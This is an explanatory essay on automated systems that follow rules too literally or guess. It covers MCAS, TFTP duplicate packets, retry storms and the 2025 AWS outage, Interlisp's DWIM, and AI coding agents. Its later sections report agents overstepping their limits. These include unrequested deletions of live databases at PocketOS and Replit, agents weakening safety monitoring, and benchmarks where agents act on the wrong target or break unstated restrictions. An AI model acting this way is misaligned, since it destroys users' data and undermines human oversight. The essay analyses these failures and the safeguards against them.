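MCAS does not fit neatly into either manufacturer's approach. Boeing designed it as a handling aid, not as envelope protection. But Boeing departed from its own tradition by disabling the cut-off in the control column, and its pilots had no warning of the change, whereas Airbus pilots learn about the protections in training.

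It is unclear from the record which approach saves more lives, because false activations like the one on Qantas 72 injure passengers and are investigated, while a stall that protection prevents may be recorded only in the aircraft's own data. The accidents show that the power to override helps more in some failures than in others. It would have done little for the passengers on Qantas 72, because the first command lasted less than two seconds. On the two MAX flights, the false commands recurred over several minutes, and a control column that could reliably stop the stabiliser would have given the pilots a chance to use that time.

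## Networks and cloud services: duplicate packets, retries and the AWS outage of October 2025

In an early file-transfer protocol, two computers could trigger repeated transmissions from each other, much as each of the pilot's corrections on the Lion Air flight restarted MCAS. Engineers named the fault the Sorcerer's Apprentice Syndrome, after the story Wiener had used as a warning.

The protocol was the Trivial File Transfer Protocol (TFTP), a deliberately simple way to copy files between computers. In *The TFTP Protocol (Revision 2)* (Sollins, 1981), the sender splits a file into numbered blocks of 512 bytes. The receiver acknowledges each block by its number, and the sender waits for that acknowledgement before sending the next block. Networks sometimes lose packets, so a computer that receives no answer in time may send its last packet again.

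### A packet that arrives late

The fault lay in a rule that let either computer respond to an old packet by resending its current one. This usually made sense, because an old packet suggested that the current one had got lost. But the packet might only be late. The IETF's *RFC 1123* (1989), a document from the body that sets internet standards, traces what happens then. Suppose the sender has reached block 5:

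1. The sender transmits block 5.
2. The receiver gets block 5 and sends acknowledgement 5, which the network delays.
3. The sender's timer runs out, so it transmits block 5 again.
4. The receiver gets block 5 again and sends acknowledgement 5 again.
5. The delayed acknowledgement arrives, and the sender transmits block 6.
6. The receiver gets block 6 and sends acknowledgement 6.
7. The other acknowledgement 5 arrives, and the sender transmits block 6 again.
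8. The receiver gets block 6 again and sends acknowledgement 6 again.

Two copies of acknowledgement 6 are now on their way to the sender, which will therefore transmit block 7 and every later block twice. In a file of 2,000 blocks, about one megabyte, one late packet at block 5 causes 1,996 unnecessary transmissions and as many unnecessary acknowledgements.

Each extra acknowledgement produces one extra block, which produces one extra acknowledgement. The loop gain is therefore 1, and the duplication stays constant unless the network loses one of the copies. But another early timeout adds another copy. In a mailing-list thread started by Stanonik (1985), Larry Allen of Apollo Computer explained that every packet would then travel three times, and that performance would soon fall to zero. Congestion makes early timeouts more likely. The IETF points out that congestion often causes the original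 delay, and that the duplicates add to the congestion, which delays more packets.

The file still arrives intact if the transfer finishes, so comparing the copy with the original would reveal nothing.

Changing one rule on one computer stops the duplication. The IETF required that the sender never resend a block in response to a duplicate acknowledgement. An extra acknowledgement therefore produces no extra block, and the loop gain is 1 × 0 = 0. Allen, who credited Michael Greenwald at MIT with finding the fault, described a different repair, in which the receiver resends an acknowledgement only when its own timer runs out. This also sets one of the two factors to zero. Noel Chiappa, TFTP's original designer, added the IETF's rule to the protocol itself in a 1992 revision (Sollins, 1992).

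The repair slows the response to packets that really are lost. Garrod (2011), in *potential TFTP bug*, reported that the fault was still present in curl, a widely used file-transfer program, more than 20 years after the IETF's warning. He hesitated to apply the standard repair because curl's timer ran for 15 seconds by default, and a lost packet would hold up the transfer for that long. A bug report to Apache, which publishes free software, describes the same fault in Apache's Java version of TFTP.

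### How retries overload a struggling service

In much larger systems too, a program that requests something from a server usually sets a time limit and repeats the request if no answer arrives. This usually works and adds little traffic when a packet has been lost, but it adds to the load when the server is overloaded. The program cannot tell from the missing answer which of the two has happened.

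*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of how retries can keep a server overloaded. The server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from another program then reduces its capacity to 600. Requests start to time out, clients repeat them, and the load rises to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the server stays overloaded.

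The server stays overloaded because requests wait in a queue until the clients that sent them have timed out. The server still processes many of these requests, but the answers arrive too late to be useful, so the clients try again. Users still make no more than the 700 requests a second that the server handled easily before. With the same users and hardware, the system can either run at 700 with few failures or remain stuck at 1,400 with many.

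Retries multiply when services depend on other services. Suppose a phone app calls a web server, the web server calls an account service, and the account service calls a database. If the app, the web server and the account service each try a call up to four times, one tap on the screen can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to a database that has stopped answering.

The full 64 occurs only if every attempt fails. If each request to the database fails independently with the same probability, the average works out as follows:

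| Database requests that fail | Average requests to the database per tap |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 47 |
| 100% | 64 |

Engineers who test such a system with occasional errors will find that retries work well and add almost no load. The retries multiply the load only when the database is close to complete failure, which is also when extra load does the most harm.

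Jones (2015), in *Naive Retries Considered Harmful*, described how spikes of retries doubled his own service's normal traffic and brought it down. He also quoted Amazon's account of an outage that September in DynamoDB, its database service. The load was so heavy that healthy storage servers could not renew their registration and dropped out of service. Amazon's engineers tried to add capacity, but the overload blocked the administrative requests this required.

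### Failures that outlast their cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) gave such episodes a common name. In a metastable failure, a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the shock has passed. Engineers had previously used many names for particular cases, including retry storms and death spirals. Marc Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty. He wrote that control engineers, hospitals and operations researchers had long known about such effects.

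Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports for metastable failures and added one case from inside Twitter. They found 22 failures at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of them. Many lasted between 4 and 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. These figures cannot show how common such failures are, because companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, and several reports were too vague to classify with confidence.

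They also tested how small a difference can separate recovery from collapse. They ran a database on three servers, with clients that waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. They then cut the main server's processing power for a few seconds before restoring it.

| Normal load (requests per second) | Cut in processing power | Length of cut | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | Recovered |
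| 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Did not recover |
| 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | Recovered |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Recovered |

In the run that did not recover, clients sent up to about 20,000 requests a second, and successful requests fell by about 90%, to 600 a second. The experiment continued for several minutes after the server regained full power. The exact thresholds apply only to this setup, but they show why an engineer who has seen a system survive one shock cannot assume it will survive a slightly longer one.

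A limit on retries gives a firmer guarantee. Let C be the normal capacity and w the largest factor by which the feedback loop can multiply the load. (If the loop also reduces capacity, w includes that factor.) Huang and colleagues prove that the system always recovers once the shock ends if its normal load is below

C / w

With at most two retries, each request can produce three attempts, so a server with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second is safe below 333 new requests a second. With unlimited retries, no load is safe. One database cluster in the survey was running at 10% to 30% of its capacity when it suffered a large shock with many retries, and it recovered by itself.

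Most operators deliberately run above this threshold, because staying below it would leave most of their hardware idle. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If a cache (a fast store of recent answers) handles 90% of requests, the two together can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests go to the database, which then answers too slowly for the results to be saved. The cache therefore stays empty, even if no client retries.

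The failure at Twitter didn't depend on retries either. During a load test on a busy day, requests piled up in memory, and the software spent more time on garbage collection, which frees memory that programs no longer need. This left less time for requests, so more of them piled up. Operators reduced the load to its pre-test level, but the success rate stayed below target until they restarted the service.

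Researchers are now trying to predict such failures. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations to estimate the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simpler model to predict whether a system has a metastable state. An engineer can calculate the worst case for retries by multiplying a few numbers, but a loop like Twitter's is hard to anticipate because nobody configured it.

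### An outdated plan at Amazon

Late on 19 October 2025, an outdated command disabled the database service DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes about 14 and a half hours of disruption. The effects spread well beyond Amazon. Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025) reported that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

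Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of servers. Those addresses change constantly as AWS adds capacity or removes broken equipment, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner regularly produced new plans listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently applied the plans, so that updates would continue if one copy failed.

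Before an Enactor began to apply a plan, it checked once that the plan was newer than the one already in use. It then worked through a list of DynamoDB's DNS names, or endpoints, and updated each. This normally took very little time. On 19 October, it went wrong as follows:

1. One Enactor started to apply a plan, which passed the check, but it ran into unusually long delays and had to retry several updates.
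2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. Another Enactor took one of these newer plans, applied it quickly to every endpoint, and started a clean-up program that deleted plans much older than its own.
4. The delayed Enactor reached the region's main endpoint and replaced the new plan with its old one.
5. The clean-up program deleted the old plan, which removed every address for that endpoint.

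At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB's main address in the region began receiving an empty answer. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying further plans, so the automation could not repair the damage.

The delayed Enactor executed a valid command too late, and the procedure did not make it check the plan again. AWS's engineers had assumed that a plan that was newer at the start would still be newer at the end, which was true as long as updates were fast. The clean-up program relied on a similar assumption, that a very old plan could not be in use. Either program alone would have done little harm. Without the clean-up, DynamoDB would have had an out-of-date list of addresses until the next update, and many of those addresses might still have worked.

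At this stage, a single deletion was enough to cause the failure, without a runaway loop. AWS doesn't explain why the Enactor was so slow, and its account is the only detailed one from inside the company.

### A recovery that overloaded itself

Engineers identified the DNS fault by 12:38 a.m. and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., less than three hours after the outage began. But customers could not reliably start new virtual servers on EC2, AWS's server-rental service, for more than 11 hours after the addresses were restored. Servers that were already running kept working.

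EC2 depends on a management program that keeps a lease on each physical server, a record that the two are in regular contact. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually expired, and EC2 could not start new virtual servers on the machines whose leases had expired.

When DynamoDB returned, the management program tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that attempts timed out before it could complete them, and each failed attempt rejoined the queue. If attempts expired after five minutes but the queue took ten, for example, every attempt would expire before reaching the front, and the program would stay busy without renewing any leases. AWS called this "congestive collapse". The collapse continued after its cause had gone, so it fits the definition of metastable, although AWS did not use that word.

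AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted some of the machines running the management program, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every physical server had a lease. But the program that sets up network connections for new virtual servers now had its own backlog, so many of these servers started without a working connection.

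This disrupted AWS's load balancers, which spread incoming traffic across many servers. An automatic health check tests the servers and removes any that fail. It began testing new servers before their network connections were ready, so some healthy equipment failed the test, was removed, then passed the next test and was put back. The constant changes overloaded and slowed the health-check system, which triggered another automatic response that took capacity out of service in entire data-centre zones. For some customers, the remaining servers could not carry the traffic.

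The check tested whether a server answered through the network, which normally shows whether the server works, but that morning the network setup was at fault. Engineers ended the problem at 9:36 a.m. by switching off automatic removal, which they turned back on at 2:09 p.m. once EC2 had recovered.

Other automated rules caused similar problems. Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, replaces a server when its security credentials expire. Credentials were expiring because of the outage, but Redshift could not start replacements, so some customers' databases were stuck partway through the change. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October. AWS's support website was set to bypass its account-checking system if that system failed to respond. The system responded with invalid answers, so the website did not bypass it and legitimate customers could not get in.

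### What the remedies cost

The simplest way to reduce the load from retries is back-off, in which a client waits longer after each failure. The IETF requires TFTP programs to do at least this. A client that waits 1, 2, 4 and then 8 seconds makes its attempts at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. If the service recovers after 8 seconds, the client doesn't try again for another 7.

Back-off works well against a short overload, because the server can clear its queue before the retries arrive. It is less effective when new requests keep coming, because waiting delays the retries without reducing their number. In the example of 700 requests a second, if every request fails and clients make two attempts each, the load still averages 1,400 requests a second, however long they wait between attempts.

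A random delay spreads retries out over time without changing their total number. If 10,000 clients lose their connection at the same moment and all retry exactly one second later, the server receives 10,000 requests at once. If each client instead picks a random moment in the next ten seconds, the server receives about 1,000 requests a second, but the average client waits five seconds instead of one.

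A retry budget does reduce the total. It might cap a program's retries at 10% of its original requests, whatever the failure rate. The table shows C / w for a database with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second.

| Retry rule | Largest multiplication of load | Load at which recovery is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Four attempts at each of three layers | 64 | below 16 |
| Four attempts at one layer, one at the others | 4 | below 250 |
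| 10% budget at each of three layers | 1.33 | below 751 |

Limiting retries hurts users when requests fail for reasons other than load. If a network fault loses 30% of requests at random, a budget that caps retries at 10% of requests lets a program retry only a third of the lost ones. At least 20% of users' requests will fail, even though the server could have handled another attempt. A longer time limit on each request also makes overload less likely to sustain itself, as Huang and colleagues found in an experiment with a cache, but clients then take longer to notice a real failure.

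Once a system is stuck, operators usually have to turn away work. They did this in more than half of the recoveries in Huang and colleagues' survey, and AWS did it with EC2. Customers whose requests AWS refused saw the error "request limit exceeded", and AWS did not finish removing the limits until 1:50 p.m. For future outages, it plans to limit incoming work automatically based on the length of the queue.

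None of these measures would have stopped the outdated DNS plan. The Enactor needed to compare plan numbers and make the update in a single indivisible step, such as "install plan 110 only if the current plan's number is lower than 110". Checking again just before the update would shorten the gap, but another Enactor could still make a change in between. The clean-up program needs a similar safeguard so that it cannot delete a plan that is in use or about to be.

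Indivisible steps make programs wait for one another, and waiting was already part of the problem at AWS, where an Enactor could be delayed while another updated the same endpoint. The check also assumes that engineers want the plan with the highest number. If they find a mistake in plan 110 and want to return to plan 109, the check will reject plan 109, and they must reissue it as number 111. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect plans, but it did not describe the new checks.

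AWS also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks. Suppose ten servers are each 60% busy. If the load balancer removes four, the other six will be fully occupied, and removing a fifth would overload the rest. A limit of four therefore prevents a false alarm from causing an overload. At quieter times, the same limit can keep broken servers in use unnecessarily. If the servers are only 30% busy and six of them really fail, two broken servers stay in use and receive a third of all requests, even though the four working servers could have handled the full load.

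## Software that guesses what the user meant: from DWIM to AI agents

The programs at AWS applied their rules exactly, including a health check that removed healthy servers. An engineer watching would have known that nobody wanted this. One possible remedy is software that acts on what people mean instead of what they say, which programmers have been trying to build since the 1960s.

The best-known early attempt was DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". Warren Teitelman wrote it at Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a research company in Massachusetts, for programmers using the language Lisp, and it became part of a system called Interlisp. *Background and Acknowledgements*, a history in the Interlisp manual, dates DWIM to 1968, though Teitelman later remembered the year as 1970.

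### How DWIM corrected a command

In *History of Interlisp* (2008), Teitelman traced the idea for DWIM to two annoyances. A Fortran compiler had once told him that the word DIMENSION was misspelled on line 70, and he couldn't see why a compiler that could detect the misspelling didn't accept the word and carry on. Later he used a teletype whose keys stuck and doubled his letters. He realised that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing, even without knowing what his program was for.

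DWIM therefore attempted a very limited kind of interpretation. It estimated which word the user had meant to type, but not what the user wanted to achieve. It worked as follows:

1. Lisp reached a name it had no definition for. Normally it would have stopped with an error message, but with DWIM switched on it called DWIM instead.
2. DWIM searched a list of names that would make sense at that point, and scored how far each one was from the unknown word. Doubled letters, swapped letters and wrong capitals counted as small differences, because typists often make these mistakes.
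3. If the best match was close enough, DWIM substituted it, printed a message and let the program continue. Otherwise it offered the match and asked for approval.

DWIM also recognised an 8 or a 9 as a bracket typed without the shift key. *DWIM*, a chapter of the 1983 Interlisp manual, shows a user defining a factorial function with several such mistakes in it. When the user asks for the factorial of 3, Lisp runs into five errors. DWIM corrects each one, and the program prints the right answer, 6.

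Users could choose between a "trusting" mode, in which DWIM made most corrections without asking, and a "cautious" mode, in which it announced each correction and waited for an answer. If the user did not answer within a set time, DWIM made most corrections anyway, unless the user had pressed the space bar to ask for more time. Teitelman recalled that people often started a computation, went for coffee and came back to find it finished, with several corrections made. Some corrections always needed approval, such as separating two words that the user had run together. DWIM normally corrected commands typed for immediate execution without asking for approval, according to the Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM* chapter.

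Undo made this guessing tolerable. Interlisp kept a numbered history of the user's commands, with the information needed to reverse them. In an example from *The Programmer's Assistant*, another chapter of the manual, a user sets a variable to 5, then to 10, and types UNDO, which restores it to 5. Users could also reverse an early edit without affecting later ones. Teitelman noted that many modern editors still could not do this.

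### "No harm is done"

The 1983 chapter defends DWIM by arguing that "no harm is done" when it guesses wrong. DWIM acts only after an error, when the user would have had to step in anyway. If the correction is mistaken, the user interrupts the program, undoes the change and makes the correction by hand. A footnote describes one possible exception, in which a wrong correction starts a destructive computation and information is lost before the user can interrupt. According to the footnote, this had not happened yet.

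A well-known story in the *DWIM* entry of the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes almost exactly that. In the story, Teitelman added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, the research centre where he worked from 1972. The editor there marked backup files by adding a $ to the filename. A programmer typed "delete *$" to remove old backups, but there were none. DWIM reported that it had found no such files, interpreted the command as "delete *", and began to delete every file on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen files.

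The entry gives no date and does not name the programmer, so some details may be embellished. The story does not necessarily contradict the manual's footnote, because the accident may have happened after 1983 or outside Interlisp. Whether or not it is accurate, it exposes a gap in the manual's argument. The programmer wanted no backup files, and there were none, so executing the command literally would have correctly done nothing. DWIM treated that as an error to correct.

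A rough calculation shows when the "no harm" argument works. Suppose that DWIM guesses right with probability p, that a right guess saves the user s seconds, and that a wrong one costs L seconds. Guessing is better than stopping with an error message if

p·s > (1 − p)·L

or, rearranged, if p is above L / (s + L). If a right guess saves 10 seconds and a wrong one takes 20 seconds to undo, DWIM only has to be right about two-thirds of the time. If a wrong guess destroys eight hours of work, it can afford one mistake in about 2,900 guesses.

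Asking first is worthwhile when the average loss from guessing, (1 − p)·L, is more than the time the user needs to answer. If DWIM is right 95% of the time and a question takes 5 seconds, it should not ask about a correction that takes 20 seconds to undo, because the average loss is only 1 second. It should ask before a deletion that could destroy eight hours of work, because the average loss is 24 minutes. But DWIM's score measured only how similar two words were, which is evidence about whether a guess is right (p) but not about how much time a wrong guess would lose (L). For example, the one-character difference between "delete *$" and "delete *" does not show how much work the correction could destroy.

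The manual and the Jargon File disagree about how often DWIM guessed right, and neither gives figures. The manual says that it almost never made a wrong correction. The Jargon File says that Teitelman had tuned it to his own typing mistakes and that it often mangled other people's. It adds that some users claimed the letters stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine".

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

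An AI agent has to guess at much more than spelling. Its user describes a goal in ordinary language and the agent works out the steps, so nearly everything it does depends on how it interprets what the user wrote.

On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing, when it found that a password or key did not match what the system expected.

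Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It looked for an access token, a string of characters that authorises commands to an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, a single command to delete a storage volume that held the live database and its backups. Railway's system checked the token and immediately deleted the volume, which took nine seconds.

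The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) instead says that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". It attributes this version to Crane, but his post mentions no such command. Railway's account, which Abdelwahab published a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also states that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Railway had little reason to invent this, since a clean-up command from PocketOS would have shifted some of the blame to its customer. The evidence therefore suggests that the agent acted without being asked, rather than misreading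 a request.

Crane and Railway disagree about the safeguards. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that this token had the widest access possible. Both can be partly right, because the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, while Crane wanted one that could change domains but not delete data. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token limited to the live environment could still have deleted the live database.

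They also disagree about backups. Crane pointed to Railway's own documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. It later recovered the database, and says PocketOS got all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* also reported the recovery.

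### A confession is not an explanation

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied with several paragraphs of apology. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record", and many headlines called it a confession.

The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model answers a question about its own behaviour as it answers any other, by generating text that fits the conversation so far. This conversation included a disastrous deletion and an upset user asking for an explanation, so the model would probably have produced a similar apology whatever had caused the deletion. Some of its statements, such as the one that nobody had requested a deletion, are still useful because people can check them against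 other records, but they can't check its statement about what it had guessed.

The text also quotes the rule that the agent had supposedly broken, which forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and the command that deleted the volume was not a git command, so the rule did not literally apply. Anyone who understood its purpose would still have seen that deleting a database was much worse than the actions it listed. Nothing shows that the agent relied on this gap in the wording, but a rule with the same purpose could have said "do not delete anything you did not create".

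### Three ways to misjudge a request

Agents' mistakes with instructions fall into at least three groups, which can overlap:

- **Over-literal reading.** The agent does what the request says and ignores a restriction that the user took for granted. An agent asked for a sales report might copy figures from a confidential file because nobody had told it not to.
- **Unrequested action.** The agent takes a step that nobody asked for because it appears to help with the task, as at PocketOS.
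- **Wrong belief about the environment.** The agent acts on a false picture of what it is working on, such as taking a live database for a test copy. This is what Woods means by a literal-minded machine.

The PocketOS incident probably involved a wrong belief as well as an unrequested action, since deleting a live database would not fix a problem in a test environment. The "confession" supports this, but the action itself is better evidence.

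More careful instructions help most when a system reads them too literally. A case from July 2025 suggests they are less reliable at preventing actions the user didn't request. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database during a code freeze, even though he had told it to change nothing. In October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

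Many other reports are hard to verify. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online, so it deserves much less weight than the PocketOS case, in which the customer and the supplier agree on the central facts. If the claim is true, the agent deleted about 470 files a second. At that rate, it would have deleted the half-dozen files lost in the Xerox story in about a hundredth of a second, too quickly for anyone to interrupt.

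### How often agents guess

Incidents like these cannot show how often agents misjudge a request, because nobody reports the times they get it right. Researchers have therefore given agents deliberately vague instructions and measured what they do.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a test service. They based each job on a documented accident, security flaw or feature of a tool, and wrote 32 versions of its instruction, 2,208 in all. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether the action would affect a contained test area or a shared live system. The files, tools and correct action for each job stayed the same. The agents acted without human approval, and a program compared the system before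 and after each run.

They tested three models in different harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work.

| Harness and model | Acted correctly | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
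| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |

Overstepping means changing the wrong thing, or changing more than the job required. All five combinations overstepped more often than they acted correctly. DeepSeek-v4 nearly always acted, so it had the most correct actions and the most oversteps. A test that counted only completed jobs would have ranked it first.

Vagueness about the target reduced accuracy the most. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct. At the vaguest level, where a phrase such as "the old one" could mean several things, only 8.6% were correct, and agents acted on the wrong object 75.1% of the time. Vagueness about the action mattered less, since an agent could often work out what to do from a clearly identified target.

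Higher stakes, meaning a much larger L in the DWIM calculation, hardly changed how often agents acted on a guess. They did so in 65.5% of runs when the instruction described a contained test area and 64.0% when it described a shared or live system.

Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer. But as the action became vaguer, the share of runs in which Claude Code asked a question rose from 30% to 63%, then fell to 50% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches to delete, while a very vague request does not.

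These figures probably overstate the danger of the best current agents, since two of the three models are small versions of larger ones. Each job also had only one answer counted as correct, so the scoring may have penalised reasonable alternatives. On the other hand, the experiment skipped approval, and the companies that make these tools offer modes that do the same.

### The rule nobody mentioned

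*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computer tasks, each written in seven versions. One version was complete, and the other six made the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the restrictions either ambiguous or absent. In one task, the complete version asked for a count of the lines in a file, the version with an ambiguous goal asked for a suitable summary, and the version with no goal named the file without specifying what to produce. Five models were tested in four harnesses, with three attempts at each version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

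| Problem with the instructions | Finished the task | Finished within the restrictions | Estimate if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous restrictions | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing restrictions | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

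Agents that weren't told the goal usually failed to finish, which a user would notice. When they weren't told the restrictions, they finished as often as with complete instructions but broke a restriction every time they finished, and a user who looked only at the result might never find out.

The zero is partly a result of the design. Each task included tools that reached protected information or broke the intended rules, and the scoring held agents to rules nobody had told them. It would be unfair to blame the agent for all of these runs. They are better evidence of how leaving out a restriction can hurt the user, because an agent can't tell that something is missing when the request seems complete.

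Agents seldom asked for help when their instructions were incomplete. They did so in 8.5% to 10.7% of such runs in three of the four harnesses, and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. Nobody answered their questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask was counted as not finishing.

The last column of the table estimates what answers would have been worth. For each run in which an agent asked, AM-Bench replaces the result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. If C is 1 when the agent asked and 0 when it did not, J is its actual success and F its average success with complete instructions, the average gain is

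E[C·(F − J)]

An agent benefits from the user's answer only if it asks, however useful that answer would be. This is why the estimate nearly triples for missing goals but barely changes for missing restrictions. Judging by the figures, agents asked about missing restrictions in only about one run in twenty. The estimate also relies on the user supplying everything that was missing, but a real answer to a single question might not cover it all.

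### What an answer is worth

Other experiments did supply answers. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 real reports of problems in open-source software. One language model shortened each report, removing many details, and another, which had the full report, played the user. If the report did not contain the answer to a question, the simulated user replied that it did not have the information.

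When the prompt did not mention asking, the agents worked from the short report and asked no questions. Every model solved more problems when the prompt required it to ask, with a relative gain of up to 74%, equivalent to going from 20 problems in 100 to about 35. Claude Sonnet 4 then performed 89% as well as it did with full reports, compared with 54% for Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model.

Most of them had more difficulty recognising when to ask. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were good at telling incomplete reports from complete ones, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. The shortened reports contained less code and fewer error messages than vague reports from real users usually do, and the simulated user could tell agents which files to change. Both may have made asking look more valuable than it would be in practice.

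More recent results vary widely between models. *LHAW* (2026) removed information from long tasks and gave agents a tool for asking the user. With the tool, GPT-5.2 solved 91% of one set of programming tasks at least once in three attempts, 22 percentage points more than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% without the tool and did no better with it.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on programming tasks often levelled off or fell as models asked more questions. It describes a model trained to choose questions that mattered to the task and that a user could answer. This model matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

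Training can also make agents ask much more often. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question about 85.6% of vague instructions. But it judged correctly whether to ask for only 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear, so it must have asked needlessly about at least 16% of the clear ones.

The frequency of questions to the user also depends on the harness. They appeared in 31.8% of Codex-5.1-mini's runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a dedicated tool for asking, but they did not test this.

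### Protection against a wrong guess

Asking better questions can help agents guess wrong less often, as can rules that developers write for how agents should interpret instructions. When an agent still guesses wrong, confirmation, narrow permissions, undo and separate backups limit the damage. Each of these safeguards could have helped PocketOS.

Confirmation makes the system wait for a person's approval. Crane argued that it must take a form that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Asking the agent to type the volume's name would have been useless, because it had already supplied the identifier in its command. The message also has to say what will be lost, as in "Delete the live database and all its backups?", because a person could easily approve "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?" by mistake. DWIM treated silence as approval, which is reasonable for correcting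 a misspelled word but dangerous for a deletion.

Every confirmation takes time, and people who see too many may approve them without reading. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved where mistakes spread furthest. In their experiment, agents exceeded the scope of the job in 60% to 77% of runs involving live deployments and shared infrastructure, compared with 14% to 38% elsewhere.

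Narrow permissions prevent an action regardless of what the agent or its user believes. A token that could only change domains would have made the PocketOS deletion impossible. But someone has to predict what each task needs, and a token that is too narrow stops legitimate work. People under pressure then create a broader one, which Abdelwahab described as the path of least resistance. Restricting the agent's own token is not enough if the agent can find a more powerful one in another file. Ji and colleagues suggest that the operating system should intercept destructive commands, so that the block does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

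An undo feature works without predicting which actions will turn out to be mistakes. Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted them immediately. After the incident, Railway extended the delay to the programming interface, so a customer in Crane's position could now reverse the deletion. The delay would not help a customer who took three days to notice, and it keeps data that someone may have had good reason to erase at once.

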